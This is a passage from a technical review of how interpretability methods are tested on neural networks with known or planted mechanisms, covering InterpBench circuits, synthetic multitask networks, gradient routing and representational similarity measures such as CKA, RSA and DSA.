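Swapping single components on test data mostly confirms this. In 11 of the 16 main models, swapping any circuit component changed the output practically every time. The most influential component outside the circuit changed the output 9% of the time in the worst model, 4% in another, and 1% or less in the rest. But in the model that copies its input, the answer key includes a component that had practically no effect when swapped, so a causal metric that leaves it out of the circuit is arguably not wrong.

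The planted circuits hold up less well under interventions not used in training. Replacing a single component's activation with its average gives similar results to swapping, but setting it to zero does not. In a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing tokens so far, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs. This may be because components outside the circuit supply constants that the model needs, which zeroing removes and swapping doesn't. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers widely distrust zero ablation, but they concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true.

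More worryingly, when an experimenter replaced every component outside the circuit with its average at the same time, accuracy fell to between 63% and 100% in the 14 models that output categories, and to 53% and 0% in the two that output numbers. The model with 0% accuracy computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", and an answer counted as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25 its accuracy is 84%, but that tolerance is very lenient for a quantity between 0 and 1.

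The model that copies its input kept 63% of its accuracy under this test, even though no single component outside its circuit mattered. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changing so many components at once pushes the activations outside their normal range. But the unused components might back each other up, so that losing all of them does harm even if losing any one does not. The training of the 16 main models could not rule this out because it swapped only one unused component at a time.

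### How closely the models resemble ordinary ones

The evidence on weights comes from the fraction-counting task, for which Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of weights in a Tracr network, an SIIT network and an ordinary network trained only to do the task. The KL divergence from the ordinary network, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for Tracr and 0.16 for SIIT. This is a large improvement, but a histogram shows little about how the weights are arranged. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would leave its histogram unchanged but destroy what it computes.

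A better test compares how the networks respond to an interpretability method. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, at a range of thresholds, ablated the components it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies of SIIT networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr networks. Networks trained with plain IIT averaged 0.86, so the strictness loss may make the networks slightly less realistic, although Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a claim.

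The gradients in SIIT models are very small, possibly because training continued until the scores were perfect, and this could hamper gradient-based metrics. The planted circuits are also much more sharply defined than the name-completion circuit that researchers proposed for GPT-2 small. Swapping a component in the GPT-2 circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. In InterpBench's version of the circuit, swapping the median component changed the output 99% of the time. Real models probably spread the computation over more components and have more backup components.

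### Several circuits through one MLP

Each InterpBench model does one algorithmic task, so it contains no pair of roles to compare. In 2024, Evan Anders worked on models that do several tasks. The resulting post on the forum LessWrong, *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, describes how to train several known circuits into one transformer so that they run through the same MLP block. The aim was to produce *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as a test for sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activations into interpretable features. The design is also the closest thing so far to a trained benchmark for shared mechanisms.

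It has four tasks, and the network answers at every position for the part of the string it has read so far:

- *Balanced parentheses.* Decide whether every parenthesis has a partner. The circuit counts +1 for each opening and −1 for each closing parenthesis, then checks that the total never drops below zero and ends at zero.
- *More left than right.* Decide whether there are more opening than closing parentheses.
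- *Duplicate removal.* Blank out each letter that repeats the one just before it, so that aabcca becomes a_bc_a.
- *Unique letters.* Blank out each letter that has appeared anywhere earlier, so that aabccabc becomes a_bc____.

Anders first trained a separate transformer to follow each circuit, to check that a transformer could learn it. Random strings of parentheses are almost never balanced, so a network could reach about 99% accuracy on the first task by always answering "unbalanced". Anders therefore added to the training data many balanced strings and many that fail only one of the two checks. A swap is also more likely to change the answer with these strings.

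To combine tasks, Anders merged their datasets and put a *task-ID token* at the start of each input. Shorter inputs can be padded to a common length, though all the models use a length of 15. Each task has its own attention heads, and another head reads the task ID. All the tasks share the MLP blocks. The high-level model runs the programs for all the tasks on every input and groups the variables that belong to the same component. Swapping a shared MLP block therefore swaps the variables of every task at once.

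Swaps between tasks cause a problem because the tasks have different vocabularies. If a swap turns a letter task into a parenthesis task, the input may contain a "c", which has no meaning in the new task. Anders considered allowing swaps only between inputs with the same task, but then the head for the task ID would get no training signal from swaps. Instead, the high-level model replaces each invalid token with a random valid one. The transformer has no access to that random choice, so it presumably cannot match the high-level model on every such swap.

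Anders also changed the strictness loss to deal with possible backups. Suppose two unused heads both duplicate a head in the circuit, and a later MLP block ignores whichever copy disagrees with the others. Swapping one unused head at a time would never reveal them. So at each step, Anders included each unused component in the swap with a probability of 50%, so that the network sometimes loses all its potential backups at once. This is a sensible precaution, although Anders only speculated that networks learn such backups.

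Gupta and colleagues at first updated the weights three times per batch, once for each loss term, because a single update on the summed loss worked worse. Anders reproduced this problem and solved it by lowering the β₂ setting of Adam, a standard optimiser, from 0.999 to 0.9, which shortens the optimiser's memory of past gradients. Gupta and colleagues then used both the single update and the random subsets for InterpBench's 69 later models.

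Training aimed for 100% on ordinary accuracy, IIA and SIIA. Anders reports accuracies on 2,000 validation sequences per circuit, or 4,000 for a model with two circuits. These scores measure outputs, so they cannot show whether the neurons became polysemantic. Anders had hoped to test this with sparse autoencoders but ran out of time. The models were released in August 2024 as *polysemantic-benchmarks*.

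Both parenthesis tasks depend on the difference between the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. An ordinary network trained on both might well compute this difference once, but a model that combined the tasks under Anders's scheme would use separate heads for them. A separation metric based on the similarity of the tasks would therefore wrongly indicate that they share heads.

### How often planting fails

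Training can fail to make the network follow the chosen circuit, and the results depend on settings that are hard to choose in advance. In a trial on four tasks, Gupta and colleagues got the best average results when the strictness loss had half the weight of the other two terms. A lower weight reduced SIIA, and a higher one reduced IIA. The random seed strongly affected the results on some tasks but had little effect on others.

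*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, August 2026) gives the clearest figures on how often planting a circuit fails. The team extended InterpBench because they wanted more planted circuits to train a neural network that locates circuits in other networks. They put 30 candidate programs from TracrBench through the SIIT procedure. One did not compile within the time limit and 21 produced transformers that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, which left 8.

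This 27% success rate is probably lower than the rate for TracrBench programs in general, since InterpBench had already used 59 of the 121 and the remaining ones may be harder. However, the check tested only behaviour, and a network can give the right answers without following the chosen circuit, so the proportion with a faithful circuit could be below 27%. Training one network to perform two roles adds constraints, and I know of no published failure rate for that case.

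Finished benchmarks need checking too. Tan and colleagues excluded one released InterpBench model as defective and another 48 because their circuits were the same as those of 8 models they kept. Many of the programs apply a simple function to each number, such as cubing it, which needs only a lookup in an MLP block. In 2024, Anders had found that some tasks in the smaller original set did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. A benchmark can therefore test far fewer different circuits than it has models.

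Excluding failed candidates also biases the sample, because the remaining circuits are those that gradient descent can learn under these constraints. A metric could do well on them and badly on circuits that are harder to plant. An experimenter should at least report how many candidates failed and whether planted sharing failed more often than planted separation.

### What the training leaves free

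SIIT determines which component carries a variable but not how the component carries it, because every swap replaces the component's whole activation. In the three-unit network from the first section, for example, swapping the entire hidden layer gives the source's x as the output in all four versions, whether the roles use the same unit, separate units, separate directions or duplicated units. The IIT loss is therefore the same for all four.

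SIIT also does not constrain how an attention head performs its role. The head can do so through its attention pattern, the information it copies, or both.

In Anders's models, the tasks share the MLP block by design, but nobody knows whether they also share neurons or directions inside it. We therefore can't check whether a neuron-level metric is right when it reports separation. Anders raises a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. If one fails to find the expected features, the autoencoder may be at fault, or training may not have produced those features.

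The way out is to plant variables at a finer level. Anders considered tying computations to chosen subspaces of an MLP block but decided against it because the polysemantic neurons were supposed to arise naturally. Gupta and colleagues propose training on subspaces as future work. In such a scheme, a swap would change only part of the activation h. If the columns of a matrix B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen subspace, the swapped activation is

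$$h' = h_b + B B^{T}(h_s - h_b)$$

To train separate directions, the experimenter would assign roles P and Q perpendicular subspaces and penalise the network if swapping Q's subspace affected P. To train a shared direction, the experimenter would have to assign both roles the same one-dimensional subspace, because within a shared plane they could still use perpendicular directions.

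## Using synthetic tasks and restricted wiring when the weights are learned freely

Instead of compiling a network or forcing it to follow a circuit, researchers can take the simpler approach of training one in the usual way, with a task or wiring chosen so that two roles should share a mechanism, or should not. But the network may not learn the expected arrangement. A task can permit sharing that the network never adopts, because training rewards correct answers however the network reaches them.

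### Two additions that could use one adder

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) found a clear case of this gap in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. In their double-addition task, the network receives four two-digit numbers a, b, c and d and outputs a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Each pair has its own input and output units. Both sums use the same operation on numbers from the same distribution, so one adder in the middle of the network could compute both.

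A feedforward network cannot put both pairs through one adder at once, because their activations would interfere with each other. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave it one pair per pass and set the other pair's inputs to zero. They also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that could add the pairs one after the other because it works over several steps.

To find the weights that each addition needs, they froze the trained network and learned a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. Every weight i has an adjustable number l_i, which starts at a value that keeps the weight with probability 0.9. The mask for pair 1 develops as follows:

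1. For each weight, draw two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and τ controls how sharply s_i tends towards 0 or 1. Keep the weight if s_i exceeds 0.5.

2. Run the masked network on additions from pair 1 only and measure its loss.
3. Adjust the l_i to reduce this loss plus a penalty, α Σ l_i, which lowers the probability of keeping any weight that the addition does not need.
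4. After many repetitions, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

The choice to keep or delete a weight has no useful gradient, so the third step uses the gradient of the smooth value s_i instead. Csordás and colleagues avoided masks with intermediate values because such masks could rescale the weights and so change the function the network computes.

They then inverted each mask, which removes exactly the weights that one pair needs, and tested both pairs:

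| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Pair 1's | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Pair 2's | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs at once | Pair 1's | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs at once | Pair 2's | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Pair 1's | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Pair 2's | 99% | 3% |

This is a double dissociation, and the two masks had few weights in common. The networks had apparently learned to add twice.

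Only half of the dissociation, the survival of pair 2, is evidence about the adder, though. Pair 1 has its own input and output weights, so removing them disrupts pair 1 however the middle of the network is arranged. Pair 2's survival shows only that pair 2 *can* work without pair 1's weights. If the middle held two interchangeable adders, like the duplicated units in version (d) of the three-unit network, each mask might have selected a different one. The feedforward network's 20% accuracy also suggests some redundancy, since guessing would give 1%. One way to check for interchangeable adders is to learn several masks for the same pair and see whether they select the same weights. Csordás and colleagues report that mask training is stable, which makes interchangeable adders less likely.

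A companion task reverses the arrangement by giving two different operations the same input and output units. The network either adds or multiplies two numbers, depending on an extra input. Here the masks overlapped more in the first and last layers and less in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

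The masks for multiplication kept 3.8 times as many weights as those for addition, so the IoU would be only 1/3.8, or about 0.26, even if every addition weight also served multiplication. Csordás and colleagues therefore also report IoMin, the number of shared weights divided by the size of the smaller set, which would be 1 in that case.

How much a network shares also depends on its spare capacity. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each scrambling and reused the later layers, but it reused hardly any weights until it ran out of free ones. When they started each new mask with a strong preference for weights already in use, sharing in the later layers rose considerably, so reuse was possible but training did not produce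 it unaided. They tentatively suggest that ordinary weights have to route data and transform it at the same time, which makes it hard to deliver data from two sources to one module in the same format.

A benchmark that labelled double addition as "shared" would have penalised metrics that correctly reported separate mechanisms. Labelling every task "separate" would be no safer, since some recurrent networks reuse the same dynamics across tasks.

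### Two modules and a limited number of connections

Restricting the wiring seems a more reliable way to create separation. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, joined two recurrent sub-networks, or modules, of 100 neurons each. Each module receives one image of a handwritten digit. The whole network must output one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). An efficient solution is for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

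Every neuron connects to all the others in its module, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules exists. The standard measure of structural modularity, Q, is the share of connections that lie within modules minus the share expected by chance. With two equal modules, the within-module share is 1/(1 + p) and the chance share is 1/2, so

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

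Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when they have no connections between them. Even at a Q of 0.4, p is 0.11, which leaves about 1,100 connections in each direction. A Q of 0.49 still leaves about 100.

Béna and Goodman measured how far each module specialised in its own digit in three ways:

- *Bottleneck readout.* The module's output passes through a layer of five neurons. After training, the experimenters freeze everything up to that layer and retrain only the final readout to name one chosen digit. The score is its accuracy.
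- *Weight mask.* A mask keeps the 5% of weights that are best for naming a chosen digit. The score is the proportion of those weights that lie in the module.
- *Correlation.* The score is the average correlation between the module's states on two inputs that have the chosen digit in common.

The bottleneck is needed because, without it, a retrained readout could identify the digit even from a module with random, untrained recurrent weights, since the module's state still contained so much of the image. This concern applies to probes generally. For each measure, specialisation is the module's score on its own digit minus its score on the other digit, divided by the sum of the two scores.

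All three measures of specialisation rose with structural modularity (Q). The bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only when Q exceeded about 0.49, at the very end of the scale. The mask measure rose from the start, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, specialisation was slight or absent on all three.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), the final version of the study, uses modules of 25 neurons and drops the weight mask. It keeps the correlation measure, replaces the bottleneck readout with a separate network trained on each module's state, and adds an ablation measure, in which the experimenters train a new readout to name the digits from both modules and then silence one module. Specialisation remained weak on all three measures even above a Q of 0.4 and rose sharply only close to the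 maximum of 0.5.

Béna and Goodman take the agreement between such different measures as a sign that they capture something real. This agreement is encouraging but weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer. They chose the 5% for the mask so that the measure would show complete specialisation at the sparsest wiring, which means part of the agreement results from that choice. The measures also share the weakness of probes, since none of them tests whether the network uses a digit's identity for its task. Suppose module 1 receives the full identity of module 2's digit but uses only whether the digit is odd. Module 1 would look unspecialised, although only module 2 recognises that digit.

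The final version mentions a division of labour that the measures do not detect. When each module had its own readout and the more confident one decided, one module often made all the decisions and the other supplied context. The specialisation score fell because the deciding module could identify both digits.

Specialisation also depends on more than wiring. It increased when modules had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them, and decreased when the two digits tended to be the same. If both modules received both images, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise two digits. Specialisation also changed over time. In densely connected networks, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When only one digit was visible, both modules specialised in it, and the second module switched to its own digit once that digit appeared. A benchmark built on recurrent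 networks therefore has to specify the time step of each measurement as well as the layer.

### Penalising weights instead of removing connections

An experimenter can also leave the wiring unrestricted and penalize large weights. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a feedforward network with three hidden layers of 300 units on five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). All the rules share the same input, two seven-bit binary numbers, and each rule has its own seven output units. The training loss includes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to or near zero.

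The team set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they kept the most important quarter of the weights in every weight matrix, except any that had practically no effect, and removed the rest at once. The extracted subnetworks mostly preserved their own rule and did worse on the others. The same pattern appeared with logical rules and images of digits as inputs.

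To measure selectivity, Shi and colleagues computed what share p_r of a weight's total importance belongs to each rule r. With R rules, the weight's score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/R}{1 - 1/R}$$

The score is 1 if the weight matters to only one rule and 0 if it matters equally to all five. A weight that matters equally to two rules and not to the other three scores 0.375. A layer's selectivity M is the average of these scores, with more important weights counting for more.

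Without the penalty, M ended at 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three hidden layers. With a strong penalty, it reached 0.88 in the last hidden layer but stayed comparatively low in the first. Shi and colleagues suggest that successive layers make the rules easier to separate. The result also fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that sharing follows the inputs and outputs, since these rules have common inputs and separate outputs.

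Shi and colleagues also trained a small transformer with two attention blocks as a control for architecture. In 23 training runs, the subnetworks extracted from it also preserved their own rules better than other rules, though how much better varied by rule. Because they trained the transformer at only one penalty strength, the control shows that selective subnetworks exist in a transformer but doesn't show that the penalty produced them.

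Shi and colleagues divide a subnetwork's share of correct bits by the full network's, so random output can score well above zero. The weakest network in their reuse tests got 78% of the bits of a(a + b) right. Random bits would be about half right, which for that network gives a relative accuracy of 0.64. Shi and colleagues also selected and tested the subnetworks on the same data. Removing one weight at a time can miss weights that back each other up.

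The test of reuse is the most interesting part for planted sharing, because a(a + b) can be built from the simpler rules. Shi and colleagues fed the output of the extracted addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork, without retraining either. They also computed the square and the product in parallel and then added the results. With the stronger penalties, both routes matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b). The parts can therefore be reused when an experimenter connects them, but the experiment does not test whether the network itself uses them to compute a(a + b).

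### Routing gradients to chosen weights

With gradient routing, the experimenter decides which weights learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed only the backward pass of training, in which the network computes how each part contributed to the loss. For a unit v that feeds into units u, the modified gradient is

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

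The factor α depends on the training example. Setting it to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 on a connection blocks that example's learning signal there. To plant separate mechanisms, an experimenter could route the learning signal from role P's examples to one region of the network and the signal from role Q's to another. But the forward pass does not change, so both regions still take part in every answer.

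The clearest evidence that the confinement can hold comes from a small network that compresses images of digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0–4 to one half of this code and 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty on the size of the code. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, and the result barely varied over 20 runs. Training on only one group of digits does not produce this separation, because a network trained that way also reconstructed the other group well.

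The separation was less clean in language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words and word fragments from virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Removing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general text. From this result alone, a researcher would have to conclude that both depended on those neurons. After brief retraining on general text and then on two virology examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for general text. This shows that virology was harder to recover, but it describes the retrained network rather than the original one.

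A related experiment on children's stories suggests a reason for the damage. It restricted gradients only for selected words in stories about forests and trees, so all other text could still update every weight, including the neurons set aside for the forest stories. If the virology model was trained the same way, general text could have come to rely on the virology neurons. Two-way separation requires restricting gradients for both roles, as in the digit experiment.

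A region can also come to handle related data that was not routed to it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another language model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Their explanation is that routed data creates useful features, which also help with related data because the forward pass is unrestricted. The error on that data falls, so training does little to build the same features elsewhere.

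Absorption helps someone who wants to remove a whole topic from a model but has labelled only part of the data. It is a problem for an answer key, especially if the roles are similar, because role Q could come to depend on features in P's region even though Q's examples never updated that region.

### When the answer is known

A design gives a known answer only if it makes the alternative impossible. Double addition could meet this standard if the experimenter fixed the wiring between modules. If a fixed router sends both pairs of numbers through one adder, and the adder gets no signal about which pair it is adding, then every neuron in the adder is shared. Giving each pair its own sub-network, with no connections between the two, guarantees separation. In both versions, the weights inside the modules are still learned freely.

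| Design | What is known | What is only expected | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed adder for both pairs, or two unconnected ones | Whether the pairs share an adder | Which neurons do the adding | Make sure no other path carries the sum |
| Double addition in an ordinary network | One adder would be enough | That the network uses only one | Learn several masks per pair and test each on both pairs |
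| Two modules with few connections | How many connections join them | That each module handles its own digit | Swap the signals between modules and test the original task |
| Penalty on weights | Which weights the penalty covers | That rules use separate weights | Test the subnetworks on new data, with and without the penalty |
| Gradient routing | Which examples updated which weights | That each role uses only its own region | Swap each region's activity and test both roles before any retraining |

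The swaps should be interchange interventions, which replace activity with activity from another input in the same role. The check should also use a different method from the metric under test. If a weight mask determines the correct labels, a high score for another weight-mask metric may only reflect errors common to both. Networks that fail the check should not automatically receive the opposite label, since a region that matters a little to the other role may be partly shared. These networks can still be used to compare metrics with each other, but not to determine which metrics are right.

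## Testing similarity scores

Similarity scores take the least work to apply of any separation metric, because they need only recordings of a network's activity. To compare roles P and Q, an experimenter runs the network on the same N inputs in each role and records the same units both times. The recordings form two matrices, A_P and A_Q, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each row must correspond to the same input in both matrices.

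### Four measures and what they ignore

*Linear CKA* compares how the two roles arrange the inputs relative to each other. The experimenter centres each matrix by subtracting every column's average, then computes K_P = A_P A_Pᵀ, a table with the dot product of every pair of rows, and K_Q in the same way. The score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_P K_Q)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_P^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Q^2)}}$$

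The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, so CKA is the cosine between the tables and lies between 0 and 1. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) gives a more general form in which other kernel functions can replace the dot product. Linear CKA is unaffected by rotation, which leaves dot products unchanged, by the overall scale of the activity, and by anything that is constant across inputs.

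*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) also builds a table for each role, but fills it with dissimilarities, then correlates the two tables. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), the most common dissimilarity is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two responses across units. With Euclidean distances, rotating the responses doesn't change the RSA score, as with CKA. With the correlation distance, a rotation can change the score, but changing a response's overall strength or adding the same amount to it in every unit doesn't.

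*Procrustes distance* is the distance that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection R:

$$d = \min_{R^T R = I} \lVert A_P - A_Q R \rVert_F$$

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Researchers usually centre the matrices first, and some also scale each to a norm of 1, which makes the distance independent of scale too.

The *angle between subspaces* compares the directions in which P's and Q's activity varies, without realigning them. The columns of U_P are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions for P, and the columns of U_Q do the same for Q. The singular values of U_PᵀU_Q are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. If each role's activity varies along a single direction, the only singular value is the absolute value of the cosine between the two directions. The measure ignores how strongly the activity varies and what each direction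 within a subspace represents. If two roles stored the same two variables in the same plane but with the axes exchanged, the angles would all be zero.

### The scores on the three-unit network

The three-unit network from the first section has four versions, which store x in a shared unit, separate units, separate directions or duplicated units. With only two inputs, CKA is 1 for any two representations that respond to x at all, so a meaningful test needs more inputs. Suppose x can be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the correct output is the sign of x.

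In the shared-unit version (a), the hidden layer is (x, 0, 1) in role P and (x, 0, −1) in role Q. The tag is constant within each role, so centring turns both into (x, 0, 0). In version (b), centring leaves (x, 0, 0) for P and (0, x, 0) for Q, and the dot product between the rows for x and x′ is xx′ in both roles. The dot product is also xx′ in both roles in (c), and 2xx′ in both roles in (d).

| Version | Linear CKA | RSA, Euclidean | Procrustes distance | Cosine between directions carrying x |
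|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Shared unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (b) Separate units | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Separate directions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (d) Duplicated unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A score that ignores rotation cannot show whether two roles in one network use the same directions. Ignoring rotation makes sense when researchers compare different networks, because unit 7 of one network does not correspond to unit 7 of another. Within a single network, unit 7 is the same unit in both roles, so ignoring rotation discards the information the experimenter needs.

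RSA with the correlation distance is sensitive to rotation, but this doesn't help it detect shared units. Without centring, it gives 0.95 for both (a) and (b), although only one of them shares a unit, and 0.12 for (c), which is just (b) rotated. The tag causes these differences because it enters the correlations across units. Centring each unit first brings all the scores back to 1.

The cosine is correct for all four versions at the level of directions, but it is the same for (b) and (c), so it gives no information about units. It also depends on activity that the network may not use. In the two-copy version of the compiled letter program, both copies hold the letter in both roles just after the attention layer, so the activity varies along the same directions for both roles. Every cosine is therefore 1, although each role depends on its own copy.

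### Combined attractors and combined tasks

Rotation-invariant scores may still be useful for the looser question of whether two systems compute in a similar way, wherever they do it. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) tests CKA, Procrustes distance and *dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA) on this question, and part of the test has known answers. DSA works on activity over time. It represents each moment together with a series of earlier ones, fits a linear rule that predicts the next moment, and compares the two systems' rules with a modified Procrustes method. DSA can therefore distinguish two systems that trace the same path at different speeds.

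The first test used trajectories of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions settle into characteristic patterns called attractors. All three scores distinguished different kinds of attractor. Guilhot and colleagues then added two different samples of noise to the same attractor at three noise levels, each half the previous one. A good score should barely change, because the underlying attractor is the same. Over 1,400 comparisons, the dissimilarity changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes distance and 0.045 for CKA.

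They next mixed a second attractor into one of the two systems and reduced its share step by step, which should make the dissimilarity fall in a straight line. Over 8,400 comparisons, a straight line explained 99% of the variation for DSA, 97% for Procrustes distance and 96% for CKA.

These differences are tiny, and Guilhot and colleagues call DSA's advantage "very slight". The comparison also favored DSA, because the team chose its two adjustable settings for good performance on this same test. When two systems were nearly identical, DSA was the furthest of the three from zero.

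The second test used recurrent networks and a compound task. The network sees two noisy signals and must pick the weaker one after a delay. The subtasks are to pick the stronger signal, to pick the weaker one, and to pick the stronger one after a delay. Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 networks per condition, with different architectures and training settings:

- *Master*: trained on the compound task, with no pretraining.
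- *Full pretraining*: trained on all the subtasks first, then on the compound task. In one condition all weights could still change in the second stage, and in another only the input weights could.
- *Partial pretraining*: trained on some of the subtasks first, after which only the input weights could change.
- *Master and frozen*: trained on the compound task through the input weights alone.
- *Untrained*: random weights.

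They measured how much each network differed from the master network with the same settings. The fully pretrained networks should be the most similar to it, then the partially pretrained ones, then the untrained ones. They made no prediction for the master-and-frozen networks.

Only DSA produced the expected order. Its scores for fully pretrained networks differed from those for untrained networks (p = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) and partially pretrained ones (p = 0.016). For the same two comparisons, the p-values were 0.92 for CKA, and 0.71 and 0.87 for Procrustes distance, so neither score separated the groups.

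DSA's apparent success depends on an expected order that nobody built into the networks. That order is based on earlier work by Driscoll and colleagues, who analyzed the dynamics of such networks and found that they solve compound tasks by combining the dynamics of the subtasks. Guilhot and colleagues did not repeat that analysis on their own networks. The evidence for the middle of the order is also weak. When they split the networks by architecture, the difference between partial and full pretraining was significant for gated networks (p = 0.046) but not for simpler ones (p = 0.22).

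In another analysis, CKA and Procrustes distance did vary with training history. Guilhot and colleagues compared networks from all the conditions and tested how well the share of tasks two networks had in common predicted their dissimilarity. That share explained 52% of the variation for DSA, 40% for Procrustes distance and 30% for CKA. None of the three measures distinguished degrees of partial overlap.

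For Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture, CKA and Procrustes distance separated untrained from fully pretrained networks, with p-values around 10⁻²⁶, but DSA did not (p = 0.75). Guilhot and colleagues trusted DSA and suggested that Mamba hardly changes its internal dynamics when it learns such simple tasks. DSA may also have missed a real change, and we can't tell which explanation is right without networks whose dynamics are known in advance to have changed or stayed the same.

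### The choice of inputs

A high score can also come from the inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues write in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that RSA has led to contradictory findings, especially in comparisons between primate vision and neural networks. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they add that high RSA scores are easy to obtain between two systems that classify objects. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) warn in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that systems that compute different functions can look alike on a limited set of inputs.

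A small calculation with two roles shows how this could happen. Suppose role P stores an object's shape and role Q its colour, each as +1 or −1 along a single direction. Linear CKA then equals r², where r is the correlation between shape and colour in the test images, so the same network can get different scores on different images. If every circle is red and every square is blue, CKA is 1, although the roles store different features. If 10% of the images break the pattern, r is 0.8 and CKA is 0.64. If shape and colour are independent, CKA is 0.

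Dujmović and colleagues therefore want more studies that manipulate the images in theoretically motivated ways. This is easy with planted mechanisms, because the experimenter knows which variables each role uses and can make them independent in the test inputs.

### Features that dominate the activity

Some features take up much more of a network's activity than others, even when the inputs are independent. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two independent features of a string of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output, so neither mattered more to the task. Yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap but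 did not close it.

Lampinen and colleagues checked that the activity they had measured caused the network's outputs. Pushing the activity along the easy feature's direction flipped the output for that feature without changing the output for the hard one. Pushing along the hard feature's direction was just as selective, unless the push was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller push because it accounted for less of the activity.

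They then used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. RSA wrongly rated two networks that both computed two hard features as less similar to each other than each was to a network that computed only easy ones.

The effect on two roles can be large. Suppose P and Q share one feature, each also has a private feature, and all three features are independent. If the shared feature is s times as strong as the private ones, then

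$$\text{CKA} = \frac{s^4}{s^4 + 1}$$

When the features have equal strengths, CKA is 0.5. When s = 3, it is 0.99, even if both roles depend on their private features as much as on the shared one. Because CKA depends on the fourth power of strength, the strongest feature almost entirely determines the score.

Correcting for this is difficult, because the bias does not always favour easy features. In one experiment on images of single objects, networks with connections that skip layers favoured shape, the slowest feature to learn, while networks without them favoured colour, the easiest. The later paper *Representation biases* (2025) points out that networks trained on both easy and hard tasks look very similar to networks trained only on the easy task because some of their computations really are similar. A high score can therefore be evidence that two networks share some computations, but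 it is poor evidence that they do not differ in other ways.

### One function, many arrangements

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out mathematically how loosely a network's function constrains its hidden activity. They studied linear networks with two layers of weights, which turn an input x into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix M,

$$(W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

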